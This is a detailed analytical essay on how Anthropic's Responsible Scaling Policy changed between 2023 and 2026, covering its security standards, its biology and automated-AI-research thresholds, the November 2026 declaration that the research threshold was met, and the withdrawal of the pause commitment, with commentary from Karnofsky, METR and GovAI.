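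Vague wording explains only part of the disagreement. Until 14 May, the text favored the strict reading, because it put employees in scope and exempted only certain agents of a state. A defender of the lenient reading could reply that Anthropic had promised to mitigate only "most insider risk" and that most employees can't access the weights, but presumably most of the risk comes from those who can.

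Karnofsky also doubted that the standard had set the right priorities. It had led Anthropic to expand its security work, which was good, but the focus on weights may have drawn effort away from duller improvements that protect against many kinds of attack. Karnofsky accepted responsibility for having stressed weight security in the past. Tightening the footnote would not have answered this criticism, which concerns the rule's aim as well as its wording.

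### From a duty to a recommendation

Version 2.2 required much stronger security for more dangerous models. Before training or deploying a model that could dramatically accelerate AI progress, Anthropic would need at least an ASL-4 security standard, able to protect the weights against states. Anthropic never defined that standard in detail, but GovAI equates it with SL4. Anthropic had also promised to pause if it lacked the required safeguards, so it was in effect obliged to reach SL4 before training or deploying such a model.

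In version 3.0, Anthropic mentions SL4 only as a recommendation for the whole industry. GovAI concludes that the company weakened its commitments on future security while keeping the protections it already had.

Anthropic's main argument for the rewrite is that one careful company can't keep the risk low while others carry on. This argument has some force when applied to theft. A state that wants a dangerous model will steal it from whichever developer guards it worst, and it may not need to steal one at all. *Securing AI from exfiltration*, a newsletter article, notes that most known frontier models from China are free to download. SL4 at a single company would therefore achieve little unless that company's model were well ahead of the others. That is a large exception for a frontier developer, because its model is the one most worth stealing.

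Anthropic also argued that it might be unable to reach the higher levels alone. Its announcement of version 3.0, *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, cited RAND's judgment that robust protection against state attackers is "currently not possible" and will require help from the national security community. RAND wrote this about SL5. Anthropic asks for security roughly in line with SL4 in its table of recommendations and does not mention SL5 there, so the quotation does not show that Anthropic had given up something impossible.

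Karnofsky made a better argument. Anthropic's leaders saw a reasonable chance that its models would cross the relevant thresholds within two years. Karnofsky saw no plausible way to protect the weights from state-backed attackers by then without pausing development or prioritizing security so heavily that the effect would be similar. On this view, Anthropic could have reached SL4, but it would have fallen behind its competitors.

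Either way, the difficulty was known before 2026. RAND published its judgment in 2024, and Anthropic already knew some of the thinking behind it, having consulted the report's researchers on the security measures in version 1.0. They issued an interim report in 2023. RAND interviewed 32 experts, including 14 senior staff at frontier AI companies, and it thanks both Clinton and Karnofsky for their help. In version 1.0, Anthropic guessed that protecting an ASL-4 model from states would take new security research and "multiple years of advance planning".

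Yet in October 2024, a few months after RAND's report, Anthropic cited that report in version 2.0 of its scaling policy and called the policy's required safeguards "achievable with sufficient investment and advance planning". It repeated the sentence in May 2025, about three months after Karnofsky began pushing for a rewrite. Nine months later, it declined to commit to SL4 unilaterally.

These statements are technically compatible. A level of security can be impossible today but achievable after years of investment, and in 2023 Anthropic may have expected to have those years. It also seems to have expected help. According to *Anthropic Revises AI Safety Policy with Risk Reports*, a news summary of the announcement, the early policy accepted that a single company might be unable to defend against states, and governments were expected to step in as the danger grew. That forecast was wrong,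 but it was about politics, where experience training models gives little advantage.

Judging what a company can build in a given time is closer to the builders' own expertise, and Karnofsky's account is less favorable to them on this point. While promoting scaling policies from outside Anthropic in 2023, Karnofsky already thought that protecting weights from states would be unachievable if very powerful AI arrived soon. Karnofsky supported the goal anyway, partly on the assumption that the companies had a better sense of what was achievable and would object to anything that wasn't.

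## Anthropic's capability thresholds for biological weapons and automated AI research

When Anthropic announced version 3.0 of its scaling policy in February 2026, it wrote that preset capability levels had proved "far more ambiguous than we anticipated". Some of its models had clearly come close to a threshold, but the company couldn't tell whether they had crossed it and didn't think the science of testing was good enough to settle the question.

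Anthropic had hoped that reaching a threshold would be a turning point for the whole industry, because it would then have evidence of danger to show other developers and governments. But evidence that leaves Anthropic itself unsure is unlikely to persuade them. The ambiguity also became one of the company's reasons for withdrawing its promise to pause.

The trouble arises because testers cannot directly measure what a threshold describes. The lower biology threshold concerns events such as someone with an undergraduate science degree making a weapon with a model's help. Nobody can responsibly stage that, so testers use substitutes, such as questions about laboratory methods. Suppose every dangerous model would pass such a test, and so would half of the harmless ones. A model that fails is then certainly harmless, but a pass only doubles the odds that a model is dangerous, so tests like this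 become much less useful once models start to pass them.

### A risk that Anthropic could no longer rule out

Anthropic's models now show enough knowledge of biology to pass most of the tests that the company can run quickly and easily, so it can no longer argue strongly that a given model poses little risk. But it doesn't think these tests alone make a strong case that the risk is high. It calls this situation a "zone of ambiguity".

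In May 2025, Anthropic activated ASL-3 as a precaution because it could no longer rule out that Claude Opus 4 could help a novice build a weapon. The company had not shown that the model could do this, but version 2.0 of its scaling policy had put the burden of proof on the company, so the uncertainty was enough to call for stronger safeguards.

This is a sensible way to write a rule about something hard to measure, and it worked for biology. Anthropic reports that it could implement the ASL-3 safeguards at a reasonable cost, so the ambiguity weakened its case for action by others more than it weakened its own protections.

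Precaution is much harder when the safeguards are expensive. GovAI notes that the old policy's higher thresholds would have triggered very costly measures or even a pause, which gave Anthropic an incentive not to declare that a model had crossed one. An ambiguous threshold makes it easier to act on that incentive, because the company can truthfully say that nobody has shown that the model crossed it.

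### The laboratory trial

To get better evidence, Anthropic supported what it called an extensive wet-lab trial, in which people do real laboratory work instead of answering questions about it. It described the results as ambiguous and gave no figures. Its announcement did not name the trial, but the description fits *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026), a study that Hong and colleagues published the same month.

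Hong and colleagues ran a randomized trial with 153 novices in a real laboratory to test whether help from mid-2025 AI models would let more of them complete a core set of biology tasks. They found no significant difference in completion rates.

This result offers limited reassurance because a trial of this size could miss a large effect. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the trial had two groups of about 76 people, that 5% of unaided novices would complete the tasks, and that help from a model doubles their chances. We would then expect about four successes in one group and eight in the other, a difference that could easily arise by chance. The trial would miss the doubling about four times in five. Doubling the number of people who could cause a pandemic would matter a great deal.

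Anthropic also said that trials had not settled the question because they take so long that more powerful models are available before they finish. Hong and colleagues tested models from mid-2025, and by the time their results came out, Anthropic had released Claude Opus 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.6.

A slow trial can still show that models have crossed a threshold, because if an old model gives dangerous help, its more capable successors probably could too. But a finding of no effect applies only to the old model, so it can't show that the newest model hasn't crossed the threshold, which is what Anthropic needed to know.

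In 2023 Anthropic thought its models changed fast enough to need testing every three months. People who train models were therefore well placed to foresee that a trial lasting longer than that would usually be out of date by the time it finished. It is less clear that anyone outside the company had a faster method.

### New wording for new weapons

Anthropic also has a higher biology threshold, for weapons that nobody has yet developed, and has worded it in three ways. Version 2.1 of its policy, from March 2025, covered models that could substantially help a moderately resourced state weapons program. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) set the threshold at the ability to "significantly help" dangerous actors, such as a moderately resourced team with expert backing, make and use weapons that could do far more damage than COVID-19. How much help would meet this threshold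 depended on the word "significantly", which the company did not define.

In version 3.3, of May 2026, Anthropic replaced the word with a comparison. A model now crosses the threshold if it can replace the scarce human expertise that currently makes such weapons hard to develop. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) describes a well-resourced team, perhaps with millions of dollars and the support of recent PhDs from top programs. The model meets the test if the team could use it to do the whole job, from designing the agent to spreading it, but would have had to recruit one of a few hundred world-leading specialists in a world with only the best AI models of 2023.

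The fixed 2023 baseline is a good choice because it captures the combined gains from successive models. If Anthropic instead compared each model with the tools available just before it, every model might add only a little, and none would ever cross the threshold.

It is hard to tell whether the new threshold is stricter. Replacing a top specialist is harder than helping significantly, so a model has to do more to cross it. But the new wording also covers weapons about as harmful as COVID-19, whereas the old wording covered only those far worse, and in that respect a model can cross it sooner. Anthropic explained only that the revision would "better track the threat model of concern". Evaluators now know what they are looking for, but they still have no direct test, because no laboratory can let a team design a pandemic agent to find out whether it needed the specialist.

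### Automated AI research

Anthropic added a threshold for AI research in version 2.0 of its scaling policy, which also changed autonomous replication from a threshold to a checkpoint. The company worried that AI able to advance AI development could bring rapid and unpredictable progress, faster than it could test for new dangers. Anthropic has since changed the threshold several times.

| Version | Threshold for AI research |
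|---|---|
| 2.0 (October 2024) | AI that can significantly advance AI development |
| 2.1 and 2.2 (March and May 2025) | Two levels: fully automating the work of an entry-level, remote-only researcher at Anthropic; causing a dramatic acceleration in effective scaling |
| 3.0 (February 2026) | A model that could compress two years of 2018–2024 progress into one |
| 3.1 (April 2026) | The same doubling, with a statement that it refers to what AI can do and not to researchers' productivity |
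| 3.4 (July 2026) | Models that could replace Anthropic's whole research staff at competitive cost, or a doubling of the pace of progress that plausibly owes much to AI and looks likely to lead to further acceleration |

In versions 2.1 and 2.2, Anthropic called the lower level AI R&D-4. Once a model crossed it, Anthropic had to write an "affirmative case" that identified the most immediate risks from a model pursuing its own goals and explained how the company had reduced them.

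An entry-level researcher is a familiar standard, but tests of separate tasks cannot easily show whether a model could do the whole job. A model may do some of the tasks far better than any new graduate while failing at others, such as noticing after three weeks that a project is unlikely to succeed. On 10 February 2026, Anthropic announced that it had determined that Claude Opus 4.6 did not cross the AI R&D-4 threshold. It added that ruling this out with confidence was becoming harder and required assessments "more subjective than we would like".

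Anthropic supplemented those assessments with a report that day on the risk of sabotage by Opus 4.6. When it launched Claude Opus 4.5, it had promised to write such a report for every future frontier model clearly more capable than that one. As it had in biology, the company took the precaution of doing much of the work that crossing the threshold would have required, without declaring the threshold crossed.

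Two weeks later, version 3.0 removed AI R&D-4 and, with it, the duty to write an affirmative case. It kept only the upper level, defined as two years of progress compressed into one. GovAI points out that Anthropic now only recommends that the whole industry make a "strong argument" for safety, though its risk reports may contain some of the same analysis. The company had replaced a threshold it found hard to rule out with one much further away. This could be an honest attempt to focus on the ability that matters most, but it also spared the company a decision that its staff expected to become harder with each model.

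METR, an outside reviewer, examined the case that Anthropic made for Opus 4.6 under the new policy and agreed that the risk of catastrophe from automated research was very low. But in its *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, METR concluded that Anthropic had not adequately supported this claim, partly because the company's argument overlooked how much AI could accelerate research before fully automating it.

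### Doubled productivity and doubled progress

Readers noticed that the version 3.0 threshold could refer either to progress or to researchers' productivity, which are very different measures. In Anthropic's example, computation and algorithmic efficiency each grow by a factor of 3 in a normal year, so twice the progress would increase effective compute by a factor of 81 instead of 9.

Suppose AI doubles researchers' productivity while the supply of computation still triples in a year. At best, the researchers improve their algorithms twice as fast, so algorithmic efficiency grows 3 × 3 = 9 times in that year. Effective compute then grows 3 × 9 = 27 times, as much as it normally would in a year and a half.

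Even this is probably too generous, because researchers need computation to run experiments as well as time to think. In a simple model in which labor and experiments matter equally, doubling the labor speeds up algorithmic progress by a factor of only about 1.41, the square root of 2. Algorithms then become 4.7 times as efficient over the year, and effective compute grows about 14-fold. Doubling researchers' productivity therefore gives the company about 1.2 years of progress in one year.

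In the same model, a true doubling means reaching 81 times with 3 times the computation. The developer therefore needs algorithms 27 times as efficient, which is three normal years of algorithmic progress. Researchers would have to be 3 × 3 = 9 times as productive. The threshold is thus a twofold gain in productivity on one reading and about a ninefold gain on the other.

Cotra (2026) made a similar calculation in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* and estimated a gain of 4 to 9 times. Cotra, who works at METR but was writing independently, then raised the estimate to about 10 times because each improvement is harder to find than the last, so researchers must keep getting faster to sustain the pace. Anthropic's staff informally reported a gain of about 12 times from their internal models.

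Anthropic's accounts of the correction differ slightly. On its policy web page, Anthropic called it a minor update that did not significantly change the substance. In the changelog, it said the changes were mostly clarifications but acknowledged "some substantive changes" to the research threshold, to better reflect what it had meant. The second description is more accurate, because anyone who had interpreted the threshold in terms of productivity would have expected it to be reached much sooner.

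### Progress that holds steady

Version 3.4 addressed the case where AI tools only offset a slowdown. Suppose computation and easy discoveries become scarcer, so that effective compute would grow only threefold a year without AI tools, and the tools bring growth back up to ninefold. Progress is then twice as fast as it would be without AI, since one year brings two years' worth of threefold growth (3 × 3 = 9), but it is no faster than before. In July 2026 Anthropic decided that this would not count, because it wanted to detect the onset of "dramatic recursive self-improvement", a process in which AI speeds up its own development more and more, and a steady pace is no clear sign of that.

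The policy now requires Anthropic to compare the pace of progress with two baselines. To meet the threshold, progress must be twice as fast as the company would expect without significant contributions from AI, and twice as fast as the fastest sustained progress it has observed without them, over at least three generations of models. AI must plausibly be responsible for a substantial part of the doubling, rather than more staff or computation, and continuing the trend must seem likely to bring still greater acceleration.

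Such changes can be read cynically. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, Mowshowitz expected that if any frontier developer's model technically crossed a threshold in a seemingly harmless way, the developer would modify the threshold or find another way to ignore the event. The July change fits this prediction, because it removed a case in which Anthropic might have had to declare the threshold crossed. But the change doesn't seem to have helped Anthropic much, because within months the evidence pointed to an actual acceleration, which the new wording still covers.

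Anthropic's August 2026 *Risk Report* lists updates to the AI research threshold and the novel weapons threshold among the changes since the previous report. A reader comparing the two reports has to account for both updates.

### Measuring a doubling

In the public version of that report, Anthropic acknowledged that AI had sped up its research considerably, though "not yet by a factor of 2". The private version was less definite. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the company's central estimate there was just below 2. Anthropic thought this was more likely too high than too low, but found it plausible that the true factor exceeded 2.

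METR read the private version and calculated from its figures that one of the leading indicators implied a factor of 1.97. It suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative to the public than "less than two". This seems right, because a sharp threshold at 2 made the difference between 1.97 and 2.00 look important, although nobody can measure the pace of research that precisely. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the models of 15 July was low but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold. Most of the relevant researchers at both organizations leaned toward thinking the models had not.

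METR also ran its own, longer investigation. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks, held about fifteen interviews, and examined internal data. They took no payment but had free use of Anthropic's models. The main public evidence is an index that combines a model's scores on many benchmarks. METR estimated that Anthropic's scores on this index had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

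The result depends on choices made in the analysis. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that other reasonable choices gave results between 1.1 and 2.9, and that including every developer's models gave 1.4. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or the company may tune its models to benchmarks less than others do. Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026) notes that recent additions to the data, including unreleased internal models, raised the estimate from about 1.7 to about 1.9.

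METR guessed, with substantial uncertainty, that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the current speedup, but thought that other factors had probably influenced its start in late 2025. Anthropic was fairly confident that those other factors explained the speedup in 2025, though it thought AI had been a key reason the faster pace continued. If factors other than AI made progress faster at first, one could argue that some of that faster pace belongs in the policy's baseline, in which case the ratio falls below 2.

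The clearer definition helped. Under the original wording, two people could have disagreed about whether Anthropic had crossed the threshold, and both could have read the text correctly. By November they were at least arguing about the same quantity. METR could check the company's arithmetic against the rule, and Cotra could compare the two documents and conclude that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold. But the quantity was still hard to measure. METR's interval extends well above and below 2, so careful people with full access to the data could still disagree about the answer.

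People without that access can check less of the evidence. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative. The company's reason was that the material could help other developers move faster. The concern is reasonable, since the threshold exists because fast progress is dangerous, but the redactions prevent the public from checking the most important part of the case.

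### The November determination

While Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public, its judgment changed over three versions of the prospectus, which *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) compares. On 26 October, the company warned investors that it might not notice a significant acceleration in its own development until after it had happened. On 2 November, it admitted that this had happened before and wrote that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. On 10 November, it announced that it had met the threshold.

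Anthropic based the determination on its overall rate of progress and on what it expected from future models, "rather than on what we have observed from current models". It also deleted a sentence saying that it had not designated any current model as exceeding the threshold. Yet in its system card on the abilities and risks of Claude Mythos 5.2, dated one day earlier, Anthropic had written that it did not consider that model to have met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain".

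The two statements are compatible because the policy lets Anthropic declare a doubling that it observes or expects, so the company can meet the threshold before any particular model does. This provision is sensible because benchmark scores lag behind the research that produces them, and a company that waited for the scores would learn of an acceleration only after doing the dangerous work. But a forecast is harder to check than a measurement. Anthropic did not identify the future models, the speedup it expected from them, or the date, and its redactions kept METR from discussing material that included forecasts for future models.

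The admission of 2 November is some of the strongest evidence of insider misjudgment in the history of these thresholds. Anthropic's own staff should be able to see the pace of its research better than anyone, and they missed a change in it. It is less clear how much the company gave up by declaring the threshold met. Companies can be liable for leaving important facts out of a prospectus, so it had a legal reason to disclose. A warning about runaway AI research may also frighten some investors, but others will see a company whose product improves itself. Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed a week later, gives an estimated price of $70 to $78 for each of 825 million shares, or $58 billion to $64 billion in all. As of 12 November, Zinner had found no separate announcement of the determination in Anthropic's newsroom or on its policy page.

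### What followed from meeting the threshold

Under version 2.2, Anthropic would have needed much stronger security before training or deploying a model that could dramatically accelerate AI progress. Under version 3.4, meeting the threshold leads mainly to a list of planned work. The company will pursue ambitious security research, keep central records of all critical AI development, and use AI to search those records for threats from people or models. It will also assess its models' behavior systematically and try to become better at finding jailbreaks than the outside testers it pays. Anthropic promises to delay development only in certain situations that depend on what competitors are doing.

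Anthropic's duty to obtain outside reviews looks firmer. It applies to any risk report that covers a "highly capable" model and contains redactions serious enough to stop readers from judging its conclusions. But the policy defines a highly capable model as one that crosses the AI research threshold, and in November Anthropic declared that the company had met this threshold while doubting that its newest released model had. On a strict reading, no such model may exist yet, in which case the duty has not begun. One could also argue that Anthropic should obtain the reviews anyway because the company has met the threshold. METR's reviews suggest that Anthropic is willing to accept outside review before it has to, so the question may not matter much in practice. Anthropic wrote in its prospectus that it was still assessing the data and "evaluating the implications", and that further reports would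 follow.

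## Anthropic's promise to pause, withdrawn in February 2026

Anthropic withdrew its promise to pause in version 3.0 of its policy, more than eight months before it declared the AI research threshold met. When it made that declaration, it no longer had a general duty to stop.

### What Anthropic had promised

Anthropic committed, in bold type on the second page of version 1.0, to pause scaling or delay new models "whenever our scaling ability outstrips our ability to comply" with the required safety procedures. It also promised to manage its finances so it could afford a pause. Customers would keep the models they already had while the company worked on the missing safeguards.

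Version 2.0 described more steps between a missing safeguard and a pause. Anthropic could first use interim measures that gave the same level of assurance, such as blocking some of a model's answers or moving its weights to an isolated network. If those failed, it would withdraw the model from use or, where the problem was security, delete the weights. It would also pause training of any model at least as capable until the ASL-3 security measures were in place. The company kept these harsher steps but expected to need them rarely. In *Announcing our updated Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024), Anthropic said that the new version maintained the commitment not to train or deploy models without adequate safeguards.

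### Two escape clauses

Both versions had an escape clause, a provision that lets a developer relax its rules if competitors proceed without similar ones. The clause in version 1.0 was very narrow, applying only in an "extreme emergency", such as a rogue state scaling so recklessly that it was likely to cause an imminent global catastrophe, and only if AI would help in the defense. Anthropic would consult governments before loosening its restrictions and make its case publicly as far as possible.

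Anthropic had also rejected the more ordinary excuse that a catastrophic risk from its model would be acceptable if other companies' models posed the same risk. In a footnote on how to measure a model's risk, it wrote that the comparison should leave out other companies' language models, to avoid a "race to the bottom".

Thirteen months later, Anthropic accepted much of that excuse in a footnote to version 2.0. If another frontier developer passed or was about to pass a capability threshold without equivalent safeguards, and so posed a serious risk to the world, Anthropic might lower its own required safeguards, because its models would add only a little to the danger. In return, it would acknowledge the overall risk, including the risk from its own systems, and invest significantly in persuading the US government to regulate. The excuse no longer required a rogue state or an imminent catastrophe.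 As GovAI points out, the clause made all of Anthropic's commitments conditional in principle.

The broader clause resembled one that METR had recommended a week after version 1.0 came out. METR suggested that a developer might keep scaling if its rivals' scaling was unacceptably dangerous and it had exhausted its other remedies. The developer would have to tell its employees, its board and the authorities that its own scaling was no longer safe. Anthropic had written version 1.0 with METR's advice, so someone at the company had probably thought about careless rivals, and the company seems to have chosen the stricter promise deliberately.

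### What version 3.0 put in its place

Anthropic now keeps two lists. The first contains the measures it plans to take whatever its competitors do. The second contains the measures it thinks the whole industry would have to take to keep catastrophic risk low, and Anthropic does not commit to taking these by itself.

The lists are nearly the same for the lower weapons threshold, because the ASL-3 safeguards already exist and Anthropic expects to keep meeting its own recommendation. They differ most for automated AI research. Anthropic recommends that a developer be able to argue convincingly that neither the model nor a stolen copy could make even a team backed by a leading state much more likely to cause a catastrophe. Its own plan for that threshold is security research, monitoring, tests and reports. Under the old policy, as GovAI explains, Anthropic started from strong protections and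 could lower them if other developers did not match them. Now it starts from weaker protections and will strengthen them if others strengthen theirs or if it has a clear lead.

Under the industry recommendations, a developer does not have to follow a fixed list of controls and may choose its own methods as long as it can make a strong case that the risk is low. Karnofsky compares this to how the US Food and Drug Administration approves medicines. The comparison is incomplete, because a drug company does not decide for itself whether its evidence is good enough. Anthropic concedes that developers may have very different ideas of a good argument and recommends that third parties judge the arguments.

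A duty to delay survives in an appendix, which makes three commitments that depend on competitors.

| Situation | Anthropic's commitment |
|---|---|
| Anthropic has a highly capable model, or will very soon, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one | Delay development and deployment until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead |
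| Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or close to one, can make that argument | Match or exceed those competitors' precautions, and delay if necessary |
| Anthropic has strong evidence that a competitor uses a significantly better protection, which Anthropic could adopt at similar or lower cost | Make a significant effort to match it, without necessarily delaying |

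None of these covers a close race in which one competitor is careless, which is the situation Anthropic says it is preparing for. The second commitment lapses if even one competitor falls short. It can also fail when every competitor is careful. Suppose there are four competitors, all with good safeguards, and Anthropic has an independent 70% chance of getting strong evidence about each. It would get strong evidence about all four only 24% of the time (0.7⁴).

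The burden of proof has therefore moved. In May 2025, Anthropic had to add safeguards because it was uncertain about Claude Opus 4, but under the new appendix it has no duty to delay if it is uncertain about its competitors. Karnofsky thinks these commitments signal intentions more than they solve a coordination problem, and that Anthropic often can't know what safeguards its competitors have, or even how capable their unreleased models are.

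The new rules are stricter in one respect. If Anthropic decides to proceed partly because other developers' models pose similar risks anyway, both the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must explicitly approve the risk report that justifies the decision. Anthropic must also describe how it compares with its competitors and what it has done to encourage regulation. Proceeding on these grounds now requires more approvals than changing the rule, which does not need the trust's consent.

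### Three reasons

Anthropic said three problems together led to the rewrite. The thresholds had proved too ambiguous to support a strong public case for action. Governments had moved slowly, and American policy had shifted toward competitiveness and economic growth. The higher safety levels required protections that one company would find very hard, perhaps impossible, to provide alone.

The three problems make each other worse. A company with clear evidence of danger might persuade even a reluctant government, and a worried government might act on ambiguous evidence. Anthropic had neither clear evidence nor a worried government, so it faced a very burdensome duty that nobody else would share. Because it had never defined the ASL-4 safeguards in detail, it could have quietly escaped this duty by making them easy to meet. Anthropic rejected that option because it would have undermined the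 spirit of the policy, and the company deserves some credit for withdrawing the promise openly.

The reasons do not all reflect the same kind of mistake. The table also includes competitors' behavior, which Anthropic's main argument for the change depends on.

| Problem | What kind of problem it was | What Anthropic already knew in 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Ambiguous thresholds | A wrong forecast about testing | Tests for dangerous abilities were "fundamentally difficult" |
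| Slow government action | A change in the world, and a wrong forecast about politics | Governments were still only discussing new rules |
| Safeguards too hard for one company | Knowable, and largely known | Some later safeguards would probably need governments' help |
| Competitors that do not pause | Knowable, and known | Other companies might build equally dangerous models |

Anthropic foresaw part of the first problem before 2026. In a footnote to version 2.2, it warned that there might be a long period in which it could neither show that a model was close to a threshold nor rule out the risk. It had planned for how this would affect its own safeguards, but apparently not for how it would affect its efforts to persuade others. Karnofsky admits to a similar mistake. He had imagined a single line that models would cross early enough for companies to avoid imposing serious risk, yet late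 enough for the evidence to persuade governments.

The political forecast was more reasonable when Anthropic made it. Karnofsky recalls that scaling policies appeared when the prospects for strict regulation were near their peak. The AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio had begun to warn of catastrophe a few months earlier, and a British summit on AI safety and an American executive order soon followed. The Anthropic researcher Sam Bowman later conceded, "We misjudged what the environment would look like" (quoted in Mowshowitz, *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, 2026).

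The third reason was the least new to Anthropic, which had expected from the start to need governments' help with some later safeguards. The promise should have included that expectation, for example by saying that Anthropic would pause at the higher levels if governments or other developers had joined in by then. Instead, Anthropic promised to pause whenever its safeguards fell behind. Even if the political forecast was reasonable, Anthropic drafted the promise poorly by making it depend on a forecast without telling the reader.

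### Whether it helps if one company stops

Anthropic mainly argues that pausing alone would let the least careful developers set the pace. The risk to society comes from all developers together, so one company's pause should be judged by its effect on the total risk. Anthropic adds that a developer that stops would lose its ability to do safety research. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes Jared Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, as telling TIME that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

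A small calculation shows how much more dangerous other developers would have to become for this argument to hold. Suppose five developers each have an independent 2% chance of causing a catastrophe in a given year (the numbers are invented). The chance that at least one of them does is 9.6%. If one developer pauses and nothing else changes, the chance falls to 7.8%. For the pause to leave the world no safer, the chance for each of the other four would have to rise by about a quarter, to 2.5%.

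Without Anthropic at the frontier, its competitors could lose a source of safety research and a rival whose good practices they feel pressure to copy. They might also speed up to win its customers. But a frontier developer that stops would no longer show the others what is possible, which could slow them down. Anthropic did not estimate any of these effects, and its argument depends on them. Showing that competitors would carry on is not enough, because in the example they carry on and the pause still helps.

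Every other developer could make the same argument. Each of the five could say that its own pause would achieve little, and all five would continue. Anthropic answers that this is why it wants rules for the whole industry. It also wrote that the situation it feared had "not yet arisen", so it changed the policy in anticipation.

But a pause might do more than remove one developer's share of the risk. GovAI suggests that it would have been a credible signal that Anthropic took the danger seriously and could have prompted others to act. Karnofsky thinks the signal would more likely fail because, as long as the evidence is ambiguous, a company that stopped would look deluded and its competitors would find it easier to raise money and hire. He adds that the leader in a race can most credibly propose a draw.

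Karnofsky still thinks a unilateral pause could be the right choice in some future circumstances, and he has a private document describing them. He opposes committing to one because he doubts he could specify those circumstances well enough in advance. His position is coherent, but it requires outsiders to trust a judgment whose criteria they can't read.

Karnofsky also disagrees with the company's framing of the race to powerful AI as a coordination problem, because he thinks some companies close behind the leaders would treat a pause by Anthropic as an opportunity. If he is right, those companies may not want a joint pause even if everybody else agrees to one. The commitments that depend on competitors becoming careful would then rarely take effect.

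### Karnofsky's account of the design flaws

Anthropic's explanation for the change began with competitors and politics, but Karnofsky says the main reason was that the company had learned what was wrong with the old policy's design. He writes that neither high risk from current models nor recent news about regulation prompted the change, and that he had considered the regulatory outlook poor for some time.

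Karnofsky had wanted scaling policies to make companies work urgently on protections, to try out practices that laws could later require, and to build agreement about the risks. A voluntary pause by one company was never a major part of the plan. He also didn't think the policies had to be ironclad to work. A company that has publicly called a protection necessary will be embarrassed if it lacks that protection, and he expected the fear of embarrassment to motivate much of the work.

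Karnofsky thinks this worked for jailbreaks. Researchers at Anthropic gave priority to the classifiers that screen for dangerous content largely because the policy required strong protection. Engineers then had to build the classifiers into the product and keep them cheap to run, other staff had to handle complaints and requests for exemptions, and the cloud companies that sell access to Anthropic's models had to apply the same rules. Most of these people had other priorities. Karnofsky thinks they would not have achieved as much without a public goal that the company's leaders supported, though he isn't sure the result was worth the effort.

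The ASL-3 target was ambitious, but the company could reach it. Karnofsky saw little of the urgency that had driven the ASL-3 work carry over to the ASL-4 targets, because the staff could see no way to reach them. They could try long shots that would probably waste a great deal of effort, or improve security gradually and hope that the deadline would not arrive soon. He compares the problem to running five kilometers, where trying for a personal record produces a better time than trying for a world record.

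Karnofsky traces the problem to how he and others chose the targets. They asked what protections would keep the risk low in theory, not what a company could build in the time available. This mistake concerns the work of an AI company, where builders ought to have an advantage. But Karnofsky was then working outside Anthropic and relying on the companies to object, and Anthropic adopted the targets anyway.

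His most serious admission is that the prospect of a costly pause, which he thought would bring the public little benefit, weighed on the company's judgment of its own models. He felt "an enormous amount of pressure" to conclude that models lacked the relevant abilities or that the safeguards were on track. He does not think Anthropic made any unreasonable decisions as a result.

Karnofsky's disclosure deserves a lot of weight, because it casts doubt on the company's past assessments and he had no need to make it. It also identifies a fault that better tests would not fix, because a promise to pause burdens a company more than any other rule and so puts the most pressure on the people judging whether it applies.

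But Anthropic could instead have relieved the pressure by keeping the consequence and giving the decision to somebody with no stake in it. Karnofsky replies that outside review was still an experiment. Few organizations are both competent and independent, many Anthropic employees have friends or may become donors in the small world of AI safety, and a company has little recourse against an unreasonable verdict that rests on secret information. These are good reasons to choose a reviewer carefully, but weaker reasons to remove the consequence before finding out whether outside review would work.

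Karnofsky concludes more generally that binding commitments are harder to get right than he had thought. He argues that a rigid promise guards against later mistakes if the company anticipated the future well, but otherwise makes it harder to do the right thing. Employees who consider a rule unreasonable may follow its wording but ignore its purpose, and may come to resent safety work in general. He had always regarded the first policy as a draft, and he says he would have pushed for a far less ambitious one if he had known how people would react to later changes.

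He also explains why Anthropic withdrew the promise instead of waiting until it was about to bind and then using the escape clause. He does not think waiting would obviously have been wrong, but in the meantime the staff would have had two incompatible plans, one built around achievable goals and one around whatever would make risk very low. He also expected that using the clause would alarm nobody, and that other developers would learn from it that they could drop their commitments as soon as these became inconvenient. Critics believe other developers learned the same thing from the withdrawal.

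### Whether the promise was conditional

Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong, had argued with Anthropic's employees about the policy for years. He says they told him more than a dozen times that the policy tied the company to the mast, like Odysseus, so that it could not give in to temptation later. In 2023 a critic complained that the policy did not make clear when Anthropic would pause. Evan Hubinger, an Anthropic researcher, replied that the conditions were "very clear", pointed to the sentence in bold, and accused the critic of not having read it.

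After the withdrawal, Hubinger replied that he had only described the text as written and had not claimed that it would never change. He said he had always held that the policies depended on governments turning them into law. Habryka found this evasive. He compared it to a website that assures a worried user that its privacy policy forbids sharing private messages, then changes the policy a week later and shares them.

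Hubinger is right that the quoted exchange was about clarity. But people ask when a company will pause because they want to know what it will do, and they learn little from an answer that is correct only until the next revision.

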